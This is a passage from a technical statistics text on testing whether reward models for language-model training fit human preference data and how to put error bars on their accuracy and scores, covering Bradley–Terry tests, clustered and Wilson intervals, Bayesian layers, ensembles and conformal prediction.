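In 1980, Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed a way to test fit when cases have few repeated labels. The analyst sorts the cases by predicted probability, divides them into equal-sized groups (usually ten groups), and compares the number of positive labels in each group with the number predicted. The test then treats 200 different pairs with predictions near 70% as if they were one pair with 200 labels.

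The test can miss errors that cancel out among cases with the same prediction. Suppose a reward model assigns a 70% probability to its preferred response in every pair from a coding set and an equally large poetry set. Labelers agree with it 85% of the time on code and 55% on poetry. The combined rate is 70%, so the test detects no error. It is in effect a test of calibration, and a model can be calibrated on average even if its probabilities are wrong for every kind of prompt.

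Janková and colleagues trace this objection to 1991 work by Le Cessie and Van Houwelingen. They also describe Tsiatis's alternative, which groups cases by their features instead of their predictions. This would reveal the error above if the analyst thought to separate code from poetry. But different groupings of the same data can lead to substantially different conclusions, and with 4,096 activations there is no obvious way to choose the groups.

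### Looking for patterns in the residuals

If a model is right, its residuals are noise and should not be predictable from the features. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, test this by fitting a second regression to the scaled residuals of a linear model. Their test statistic measures how well the second regression predicts those residuals. They simulate the statistic to find out how large it gets by chance, and in high dimensions they do this with artificial datasets generated from the fitted model.

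Janková and colleagues extended the idea to logistic regression and related models. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Split the labelled examples at random into two halves and fit a logistic regression to each, with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
2. Compute the residuals on the first half, and train a flexible model to predict them from the features. The researchers used a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
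3. Apply the forest to the features of the second half. Remove from its predictions, as far as possible, whatever a linear combination of the features can reproduce, and scale the result to length one. This gives a weight $w_i$ for each example.
4. Divide each residual in the second half by the standard deviation predicted for its label, giving $R_i$, and compute $T=\sum_i w_iR_i$. If the logistic model is right, $T$ is approximately standard normal. A value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

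The split is needed because a forest can find patterns in noise. If the forest learned its weights from the same residuals that enter $T$, the statistic would be large even for a correct model. The removal in step 3 corrects for the lasso penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and leaves some of the linear signal in the residuals. Without this step, the test could reject a correct formula because of the shrinkage.

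In simulations with 300 observations and 10 features, Janková and colleagues added squared terms or interactions to a logistic model and compared their residual-prediction test with two versions of Hosmer–Lemeshow and one other standard test. All four tests kept false positives under control. The residual-prediction test detected the added terms considerably more often than the others in most of the six settings, even though its final statistic used only 150 observations.

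The test's power depends on whether the forest finds the pattern that the logistic model misses. When the logistic model is wrong, the expected value of $T$ is roughly the overlap between the weights $w_i$ and that pattern. If the forest finds some other pattern, or none, the overlap is close to zero and the test passes the wrong model about as often as a correct one. Replacing the forest with a neural network changes which errors the test can detect. No choice gives good power against every error, because an analyst with limited data has to look for some patterns at the expense of others.

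When there are at least as many activations as examples, some linear probe can usually reproduce the true probability at every example, so the linear form can't be wrong on those examples. Janková and colleagues therefore test whether a sparse model fits, with most coefficients equal to zero. Their bound on the error in the p-value includes a term of order $s\log p/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, $p$ is the number of activations and $n$ is the number of examples in each half of the data. With 4,096 activations, 2,500 examples in each half and 50 nonzero coefficients, this term is about 8, but it should be close to zero. A ridge probe usually gives every activation some weight, so it is even further from the sparse case that the theory covers.

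### Testing a finished model

The test in *GRASP* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) works for any classifier, including a neural network whose internals are unknown, because it needs only the model's predicted probabilities and fresh labels. For each held-out case with predicted probability $\hat\pi$, the analyst draws a random number $u$, uniformly between 0 and $\hat\pi$ if the label is positive and uniformly between $\hat\pi$ and 1 if it is negative. If the predictions equal the true probabilities, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To test this, the analyst can count how many fall into each of, say, ten equal bins and apply Pearson's test to the counts.

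Suppose a reward model gives its preferred response a 70% chance of being picked in each of 1,000 pairs, but labelers pick that response only 60% of the time. Each of the lowest seven bins should receive about 86 numbers, and each of the top three about 133, instead of 100. Pearson's statistic averages about 57, against a 5% cut-off of 16.9. That cut-off is valid only in large samples. Javanmard and Mehrabi also give a version of the test that controls false positives at any sample size, but it has much less power. In this example it halves the statistic and raises the cut-off to 30, so it would miss the error more than half the time.

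With a tolerance, the analyst can also test whether the average gap between predicted and true probabilities is at most, say, 5 percentage points, instead of exactly zero. This answers the common complaint that no model is exactly right, so a large enough sample will reject any of them. The largest tolerance that the test rejects gives a lower confidence bound on the misfit, such as "at least 4 points on average". With another measure of distance, the bound applies to how far the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable from the same inputs. Held-out loss alone doesn't show this excess, because part of that loss comes from disagreement among labelers that no model could predict.

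There is no matching upper bound, so the misfit can be large even when the lower bound is zero, as in the code and poetry example. The random numbers $u$ fall below 0.7 in 85% of coding pairs and 55% of poetry pairs, which averages to the 70% that the model predicts, so the bins fill evenly. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that this kind of gap can remain even with unlimited bins. To test for a perfect fit, they describe a version that trains a second model to predict $u$ from the features and compares its error with the error on purely random numbers. This version could detect the misfit in the example, because $u$ averages 0.43 for code and 0.58 for poetry.

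GRASP tests one fitted model, which can be wrong because the developer had too few training examples, even when its formula is right. A rejection is therefore not evidence against the formula itself. Janková and colleagues test whether any sparse coefficients would fit the data, which is closer to claim 3.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry form

The Bradley–Terry model makes a prediction that anyone with repeated labels can check. The log-odds that labelers prefer A to B equal the difference in scores, so log-odds add along a chain:

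$$\log\frac{P(A\succ C)}{P(C\succ A)}=\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}+\log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}.$$

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each step contributes log-odds of 0.847. The sum is 1.695, so A should beat C 84.5% of the time.

Suppose labelers prefer A to C only 75% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.099. The discrepancy is 0.596. An observed rate $p$ from $n$ labels has log-odds with a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, and the three variances add. With 200 independent labels per pair the standard error is

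$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{1}{0.21}+\frac{1}{0.21}+\frac{1}{0.1875}\right)}\approx 0.27,$$

so $z$ is about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.03. With 20 labels per pair and the same observed rates, $z$ is about 0.7 and the p-value about 0.5. If these are the true rates, a study with 20 labels per pair would detect the problem only about 11% of the time, and even one with 200 would miss it about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes around 330 labels per pair. A pass on 20 labels is therefore almost no evidence for the formula.

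Very large samples have the opposite problem, because the test can reject a reward model over an error too small to make most developers give it up. If the true rate for A against C is 84.0% instead of 84.5%, 100,000 labels per pair would typically give a p-value of about 0.005.

The check also needs all three pairs. With labels for A–B and B–C alone, two score differences can match any two rates, so nothing is left to test. Collecting labels as rankings can also hide cycles in a labeler's preferences. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at once, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are always transitive, even if the same labeler, shown the pairs one at a time, would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

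With many items the number of triples grows quickly. Nine responses have 84, and about four of those would fail at the 5% level by chance. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a single test for the whole set. They picture a process that moves from item to item, and is more likely to move to an item the more often that item wins. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of time that the process spends at item $i$ in the long run. If all comparisons follow Bradley–Terry, then for every compared pair

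$$P(j\text{ beats }i)=\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the process spends a third of its time at each item. The formula then gives 50% for every pair, 20 points from the actual rates. The test statistic estimates the sum of the squared gaps between the formula's rates and the actual ones, weighted by the shares. It leaves out pairs with only one label, because a single label isn't enough to distinguish a real gap from noise.

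Makur and Singh also show that when each pair of $n$ items is compared $k$ times, the smallest typical gap that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Quadrupling the labels per pair halves it, and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Seshadri and Ugander had already studied the limits of testing the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on offer. Bradley–Terry follows from this assumption. According to Makur and Singh, Seshadri and Ugander's limits scale with $n$ and $k$ in the same way for paired comparisons.

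Makur and Singh show that even a small violation, of order $1/\sqrt n$, can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate. They also stress that no test can assess pairs that nobody compared. The cyclic preferences described earlier would therefore pass if the dataset had no comparisons of A with C.

### Mixed preferences

Labelers with ordinary preferences can produce a figure close to the 75% in the chain example. Suppose half choose at random and the other half follow Bradley–Terry exactly, preferring A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and therefore A to C 98.8% of the time. Pooling the two groups gives 70%, 70% and 74%, which does not fit Bradley–Terry even though each group does separately.

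Bradley–Terry follows if the quality of each response is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a fixed shape that only shifts up or down between responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model can't represent a response that splits annotators into two camps. Bradley–Terry can still fit some disagreement. For example, a score difference of 0.85 reproduces a 70 to 30 split among labelers on a single pair.

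Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, offer indirect evidence that one score hides several kinds of preference. They took the differences in activations between preferred and rejected responses and found the 100 directions along which these differences vary most, each of which can serve as a reward model. On test comparisons about user-friendliness, a single reward trained on top of a 2-billion-parameter model was right 50.6% of the time, while the best of the 100 directions was right 79.8% of the time. On humor, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%.

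The researchers picked the best direction on the same test items, so these figures are too optimistic, but the selection can't explain the whole gap. With about 80 items per category, the best of 100 independent coin-flippers would be right around 64% of the time, well below 79.8%. The gap is smaller with a better base model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the single reward was right 71.9% of the time on user-friendliness and the best direction 89.9%. Across all five categories combined, the single reward was right 85.3% of the time, slightly more than the best of the 100 directions at 83.9%. The results suggest that people apply different criteria in different comparisons, but they don't test Bradley–Terry, because a reward model that takes the prompt as input can in principle learn to score humor higher when the prompt calls for it.

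### What the fitted reward means when the form is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of assuming that true scores exist. They show that the usual training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$E_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

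Here $\omega$ is the actual rate at which $y$ is preferred to the other response. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted rate is from $\omega$, and the average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. The target of training is therefore the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted rates are closest to the actual ones on the dataset's mix of pairs. Least squares similarly finds the best linear approximation when the true mean is not linear.

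In the chain example with equal numbers of labels, the closest model predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 79% for A over C. The actual rates are 70%, 70% and 75%. Keeping the total error small makes all three predictions wrong. As in the cyclic example, the fit depends on the mix of pairs. If A is compared with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs is compared, the predictions become 64%, 64% and 76%.

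More data doesn't remove such errors. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of artificial comparisons among 16 items. One set followed Bradley–Terry, and the other violated it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley–Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't.

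They also identify a situation in which the formula is guaranteed to hold. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two separate sources, drawn independently of each other, the comparisons fit Bradley–Terry exactly with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that each source produces $y$. Suppose a developer takes every preferred response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to have written the text. If a certain response is four times as likely to come from the strong model, it scores $\log 4$, or 1.39, whether it is more accurate or merely uses the strong model's favorite layout. No goodness-of-fit test on such comparisons could find a fault, but claim 4 remains open, as it does when labelers favor familiar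 formats.

Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between the two responses as a warning sign, for example when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one. It does not prove that the formula fails, because dependent responses can still have win rates that fit it. Standard independence tests exist for simple data, but the researchers expect them to be hard to apply to high-dimensional preference data.

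The mix of pairs in a dataset also limits how well a good fit generalizes. Pukdee and colleagues define a dataset's connectivity to a test set, which is low when two candidate rewards can agree on nearly all of the dataset's comparisons and still disagree about the test responses. They trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Among the other datasets, HH-RLHF, which emphasizes safety, produced larger score differences than SHP but had less than a quarter of SHP's connectivity to the test set. The reward trained on HH-RLHF was 74.0% accurate, compared with 78.4% for the one trained on SHP. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

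### Using a rejection to find the error

Even if every model is wrong and a large enough sample will show it, the calculations behind a rejection often indicate where the model fails and by how much. In the code and poetry example, a second model trained on the residuals would show that on code, labelers side with the reward model 15 percentage points more often than predicted, and on poetry, 15 points less often. The developer could respond by collecting more poetry comparisons or by making the reward model less confident about poetry.

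The same is true of tests on repeated labels. Pearson's statistic for the best fit to the chain example, with 200 labels per pair, is about 4.8, and the comparison of A with C contributes the most to it. To find out whether mixed preferences are the cause, the developer could repeat the test on each labeler's labels separately. The discrepancy will disappear if half the labelers choose at random and the rest follow Bradley–Terry, but it will remain if individual labelers have cyclic preferences.

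Searching through dozens of topics, like testing a probe at every layer, can also turn up patterns that are only noise, so the developer should measure a suspected failure again on fresh comparisons. The second measurement gives the size of the error in percentage points, which is more useful than the p-value for deciding whether to change the model.

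## Error bars on accuracy and on individual scores

An error rate measured on fresh comparisons is still an estimate. An error bar describes how much that estimate would vary if some part of the study had gone differently. Different kinds of error bars account for different parts.

| Error bar on | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| a measured accuracy | the choice of test examples | the fitted model |
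| the fitted model | the training data, the random seed or both | usually the test examples |
| one score | the training data, by way of the fitted parameters | the prompt, the response and the formula |

The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a reward model with five seeds and tests all five versions on the same 500 pairs. If the accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, training is stable, but all five figures may still be too high because those 500 pairs happen to be easy. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars cover, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

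### Accuracy on a test set

If a reward model picks the preferred response in 90% of 500 independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{500}}=0.0134,$$

and the 95% interval is 90% ± 2.6 points.

Now suppose the pairs come from only 100 prompts, with five pairs each. If a model misjudges one pair from a prompt about tax law, it is more likely to misjudge the other four. If the correlation between its results on two pairs from the same prompt is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(5-1)\times 0.5=3$. The interval widens to ±4.6 points, as if there were only 167 independent pairs. With that correlation, even unlimited pairs from one prompt give no more information than two independent pairs, so it helps far more to add prompts than to add pairs to the existing ones.

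Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't require knowing the correlation in advance. Suppose there are $n$ pairs in all, and the model gets $k_c$ of the $m_c$ pairs for prompt $c$ right. If $\bar s$ is its overall accuracy, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\big(k_c-m_c\bar s\big)^2}.$$

The squared terms are large when the model tends to get all the questions in a cluster right or all of them wrong. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 and the ordinary one was 0.86. Clustering made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test (0.51 clustered, 0.46 ordinary).

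Two reward models tested on the same pairs need a different calculation. Suppose model A gets 90% of 500 independent pairs right and model B gets 88%. Treating the two results as separate studies gives a difference of 2 ± 3.9 points, which is compatible with no difference at all. But the models probably find the same pairs hard. Say that A alone is right on 15 pairs, B alone is right on 5, and on the other 480 they are both right or both wrong. Miller recommends taking the difference $d_i$ between the two results on each pair, which is 1, −1 or 0 here, and using

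$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)/n}.$$

This gives 2 ± 1.7 points, so A's lead is significant at the 5% level. If the pairs come in groups, the clustered formula also works for the differences, where $k_c$ is the sum of the differences for prompt $c$ and $\bar s$ is their overall average.

### Small test sets and rare errors

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent results approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

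The usual interval fails when a probe gets 20 out of 20 right. The estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is 100% ± 0. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers. At 19 out of 20, the usual interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy $p$ for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely before the data are seen, and gives almost the same lower limit for a perfect score. For 90% accuracy on 500 pairs, the Wilson interval is 87.1% to 92.3%, and the choice of method hardly matters at that size.

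Clustered standard errors were also too small in the simulations of small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster achieved the right coverage. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model. But when the distribution of true accuracies differed from the one it assumed, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

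A monitor for deception may need an error rate so low that the test contains no errors. Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on 300 honest responses. If its true false-alarm rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% when $p=0.01$. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the 95% level. For $n$ responses without a false alarm, the upper bound is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. This is called the rule of three. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest responses without a false alarm, and even a probe at that bound would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million honest responses. The rule assumes that the responses are independent. If the 300 responses answer only 60 prompts, and responses to the same prompt always give the same result, the bound is about $3/60$, or 5%.

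The same arithmetic applies to missed cases, which are often scarcer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested probes for medical hazards on 400 cases. Half were real patient messages, and only 12 of those described a hazard. Even a probe that caught all 12 could be missing up to 22% of hazards in real messages.

### Reporting the best layer

Basu and colleagues fitted probes at all 28 layers of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. They reported an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer, with a 95% interval of 0.968 to 0.993. The lowest AUROC at any layer was 0.954. An interval for the best layer accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test cases but not from the choice of layer, unless the researchers reselect the best layer in every bootstrap sample.

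The highest of many accuracy estimates is usually too high, because choosing it favors probes that did well on the test cases by chance. Suppose 28 probes, one per layer, all have a true accuracy of 80%, and 400 test cases give each a standard error of 2 points. If their errors are independent, the best probe will score about 84% on average. If the correlation between any two probes' errors is 0.9, which is more plausible for neighboring layers, the best will score about 81.3%. Reporting the highest accuracy among many reward-model checkpoints creates the same bias. Testing the chosen layer or checkpoint on new cases removes it. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can be by chance alone.

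Choosing the best layer inflates the medical-hazard result only slightly. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.006, so picking the best of even 28 equally good layers with independent errors would raise the AUROC by only about 0.013. The makeup of the test set matters more. Physicians wrote half of the cases, which included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half, real messages, included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only recognized which half a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must have picked up something more to reach 0.982, but the pooled figure doesn't show how well it separates hazards from harmless cases within either half, and resampling the same 400 cases with this mix can't show that either.

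### How disagreement limits accuracy

If 70% of labelers prefer A to B, no reward model can predict a random labeler's choice on that pair more than 70% of the time without knowing who the labeler is. The highest attainable accuracy on a test set is the share of labelers who side with the majority on each pair, averaged over all pairs.

The rate at which two labelers agree doesn't determine this ceiling. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would happen if labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair, making the ceiling 84%. It would also happen if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, making the ceiling 72.6%. The reward models' 72.4% accuracy on labelers in the training set could therefore be almost at the ceiling or more than 11 points below it. Collecting several labels per pair could distinguish the two cases, unlike an error bar of ±0.4.

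Repeated labels also make the accuracy estimate more precise. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. A reward model gives the same answer every time, so here the second part comes from the labelers. Suppose the share of labelers who agree with the model is spread evenly between 60% and 100% across pairs. Adding a second label to every pair then reduces the variance of the accuracy estimate by 46%, compared with 50% from using the same number of labels on new pairs. Relabeling is therefore slightly less precise, but it lets the developer measure how often labelers disagree.

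### A confidence interval for a reward

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive error bars for individual scores. They allow some annotators to be more reliable than others. For an annotator with characteristics $v$, such as age and education, the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,v)=\sigma\Big(s(v)\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

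The quantity $s(v)$ is called the annotator's rationality. When $y_1$ is better by one point, an annotator with $s=2$ picks it 88% of the time, one with $s=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time, and one with $s=0$ chooses at random. An annotator with negative $s$ tends to pick the worse response. The reward is $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ holds activations from a fixed network, and the rationality is $s(v)=\psi_0(v)+\gamma\cdot\psi(v)$. The term $\psi_0$ has no coefficient to estimate. Without this term, doubling every reward and halving every rationality would leave all predictions unchanged.

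The loss is convex in $\theta$ if $\gamma$ is fixed, and in $\gamma$ if $\theta$ is fixed, but not generally in both. The algorithm therefore alternates between a step that improves one and a step that improves the other. If it starts close enough to the true values and runs long enough, then as the number of comparisons $n$ grows,

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\to N(0,J^{-1}),\qquad J=I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}I_{\gamma\theta}.$$

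The blocks $I$ are the parts of the Fisher information per comparison that concern $\theta$, $\gamma$ and the two together. The subtraction reflects the information lost because the rationality also has to be estimated. A 95% interval for one score is

$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\hat J^{-1}\phi/n}.$$

In simulations with three reward parameters and two rationality parameters, intervals for four scores contained the true values 91.7% to 94.3% of the time with 200 comparisons and 94.9% to 95.3% with 600.

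The researchers then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from about 1,500 people, using 2,048 activations from a small language model, OPT-1.3B, and used it to compare two other language models on 805 prompts. For each prompt, they calculated an interval for the difference between the two responses' rewards and called a tie if the interval included zero. In one example, two film reviews with rewards of 0.494 and 0.472 tied because the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183. Counting each tie as half a win, the first model's win rate over all prompts was 50.4%, or six more wins than losses. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, not an evaluation of the models.

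Their formula for the difference adds the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models and can be treated as independent. But the uncertainty comes from $\hat\theta$, which both scores share. The variance of the difference should be

$$(\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top}\hat J^{-1}(\phi_1-\phi_2)/n.$$

Two responses with identical activations would get the same score whatever $\theta$ was, so the interval for the difference between their scores should have zero width. Adding the variances gives it a positive width anyway. If the errors in the two film reviews' scores had equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the interval should be about ±0.37 instead of ±1.16. The published intervals are too wide when the two errors are positively correlated, as they probably are for similar responses, and too narrow when the correlation is negative. The paper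 gives an upper bound on the variance for dependent responses, but using it makes the interval even wider.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Best-of-$N$ selection generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the response with the highest lower confidence bound instead, to avoid responses that score well only because their reward estimates are uncertain. They prove that the average loss in reward, compared with always picking the best candidate, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is smaller if the comparisons include responses similar to the best ones.

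To test this, they generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected ones with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. With 20 candidates per prompt, responses selected by lower bound averaged 254.7 and those selected by score averaged 253.0. With 128 candidates, the averages were 249.7 and 244.3. Lower bounds gave the higher average in 17 of 20 comparisons, including variants that penalize unusual or short responses. With the basic method, the improvement was between 0.7% and 2.2%, and the published table has no error bars. Both averages were lower with 128 candidates than with 20, so using the lower bound did not prevent the decline.

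The lower bound also depends on where each feature's zero point is set, which no comparison can determine. Suppose a single feature has an estimated coefficient of 1 with a standard error of 0.6, and two responses have feature values of 1 and 2. Their scores are 1 and 2, and their lower bounds are −0.18 and −0.35, so the rule picks the first response. Now subtract 2 from the feature for every response. Every score difference and predicted preference stays the same, but the lower bounds become −2.18 and 0, so the rule picks the second. Computing the bound on each candidate's score difference from a common reference response would remove this dependence, but the result would then depend on the reference.

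### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that the number of comparisons grows without limit while the number of features stays fixed. Training on 80% of the data left about 33,800 comparisons for 2,048 features, or about 16.5 per feature. In Sur and Candès's framework, unpenalized coefficients are still 17% too large at ten comparisons per feature. Good coverage in simulations with three reward parameters is weak evidence of good coverage in a model with 2,048.

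The theory also treats comparisons as independent, but each annotator supplied about 28 of them. If the contributions of one annotator's comparisons to the estimate had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard errors should be almost twice as large. The interval for the effect of fluent English on rationality (0.009, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.014) would then include zero. The effect for ages 55 to 64 (0.283, with an interval of 0.277 to 0.289) would remain significant.

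The activations come from a fixed network, so the assumption of known features holds by construction, but the intervals don't include how much the scores would change with a different network. The reward must also be linear in those activations. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between its responses, so comparisons alone can't determine a single score. An interval for a single score is possible here only because the linear formula rules out a separate constant for each prompt.

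Finally, the preference model assumes that annotators share one reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it. If half of them like jokes and half dislike them, no value of $s(v)$ can represent both groups correctly unless one group's preferences happen to match the whole reward with its sign reversed. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the estimates converge to a best approximation. The standard errors from the formula above are then generally wrong, because it uses the inverse Fisher information instead of the sandwich estimator.

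### Bayesian layers and ensembles

A Bayesian last layer gives similar error bars by a different route. It starts with a normal prior for the weights of a linear layer on top of a network. It then approximates their distribution after training by a normal curve centered on the best fit. The standard deviation of a score is

$$u=\sqrt{h^{\top}H^{-1}h},\qquad H=\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}+\lambda I,$$

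where $h$ is the response's activations, $\Delta_i$ is the difference in activations for training pair $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Apart from the prior, $H$ is the Fisher information for a reward model with a frozen network. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that this needs only one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix. The prior keeps the calculation possible with fewer comparisons than activations, but the width then depends heavily on $\lambda$ in directions that the data don't cover.

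An ensemble consists of several reward models trained with different seeds, and sometimes on different resamples of the data. The average of the models' scores serves as the ensemble's score, and their standard deviation as the error bar. If only the seeds differ, the spread doesn't measure sampling error in the data. For example, a linear probe with a ridge penalty, trained to convergence, reaches the same solution from every seed, so the spread is zero even with 50 training examples. Training each member on a different resample makes the spread include sampling error.

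The arbitrary zero of a reward also distorts the spread between ensemble members. Two reward models that differ only by a constant of 10 agree on every comparison, but their scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 on every response. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several of these methods, prevents this with a penalty that keeps each member's scores centered on zero. It also tests an ensemble that needs less compute, which trains one model and switches off random parts of its last activations each time it scores a response.

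The researchers trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark. They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses didn't overlap, and ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble of small networks on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods keep the starting model frozen, and they did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

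The Bayesian layer in the comparison omits the factor $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ to save computation. This factor is never above 0.25, so omitting it makes the data look at least four times as informative as they are. Where the data outweigh the prior, $u$ is then at most half its correct size. Scaling all the intervals by one factor can correct this on average, but not for each response.

### Conformal intervals

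Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the formula. *PERRY* (2025) describes the simplest version, which sets aside some labelled data to measure the model's errors. Suppose a reward model predicts the rating a person would give, and 99 rated responses were held out of its training. The developer sorts the 99 absolute errors and finds that the 90th smallest is 1.2. The interval for a new response is the model's predicted rating ± 1.2. If the new response is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The person's rating therefore falls within the interval at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, although a worse model gives wider intervals.

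This guarantee applies to the observed rating, not to an unobservable underlying reward. It also holds only on average, so intervals that cover 90% of ratings overall may cover 99% for code and 81% for poetry. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) makes the interval width vary by training the reward model to predict a range of quantiles, but its coverage guarantee still requires exchangeability.

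*Range-GRPO* (2026) notes that training a policy can break exchangeability, because the policy's new responses differ from those used for calibration. The loss of coverage depends on the shift and can be large. In *SteelAgent* (2026), a materials science study, 90% intervals covered only 37.6% of the measurements when the researchers held out one whole source of data on the strength of steel.

*C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage using the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It calibrates a language model's intervals on school mathematics with a target coverage of 88%. Coverage stays well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The bound is often too weak to be useful for text. If a classifier can distinguish calibration inputs from new inputs 95% of the time,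 with equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.9 and an 88% interval has no guaranteed coverage.

A weighted version gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new data. The weights are ratios of probabilities under the two distributions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high dimensions as a major practical obstacle.

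### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

These error bars measure only sampling error, and don't include any gap between what the study estimated and what it was meant to measure. In the earlier example, where labelers favor a familiar format, B is estimated to be 0.5 points better than A but is actually 0.5 points worse. The 95% interval for B's estimated lead is 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 independent labels and 0.46 to 0.54 with 10,000, and neither interval includes the true value.

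In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a Bloody Mary recipe. The first response gave a recipe for a Bloody Maria, which uses tequila instead of vodka. The second described the right drink but then continued with unrelated messages to strangers. The interval for the reward difference was 0.384 to 2.708, so the first response counted as significantly better. A user might well prefer it despite the wrong spirit, but the interval is no evidence that the reward model detected the error.

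## Calibration checks

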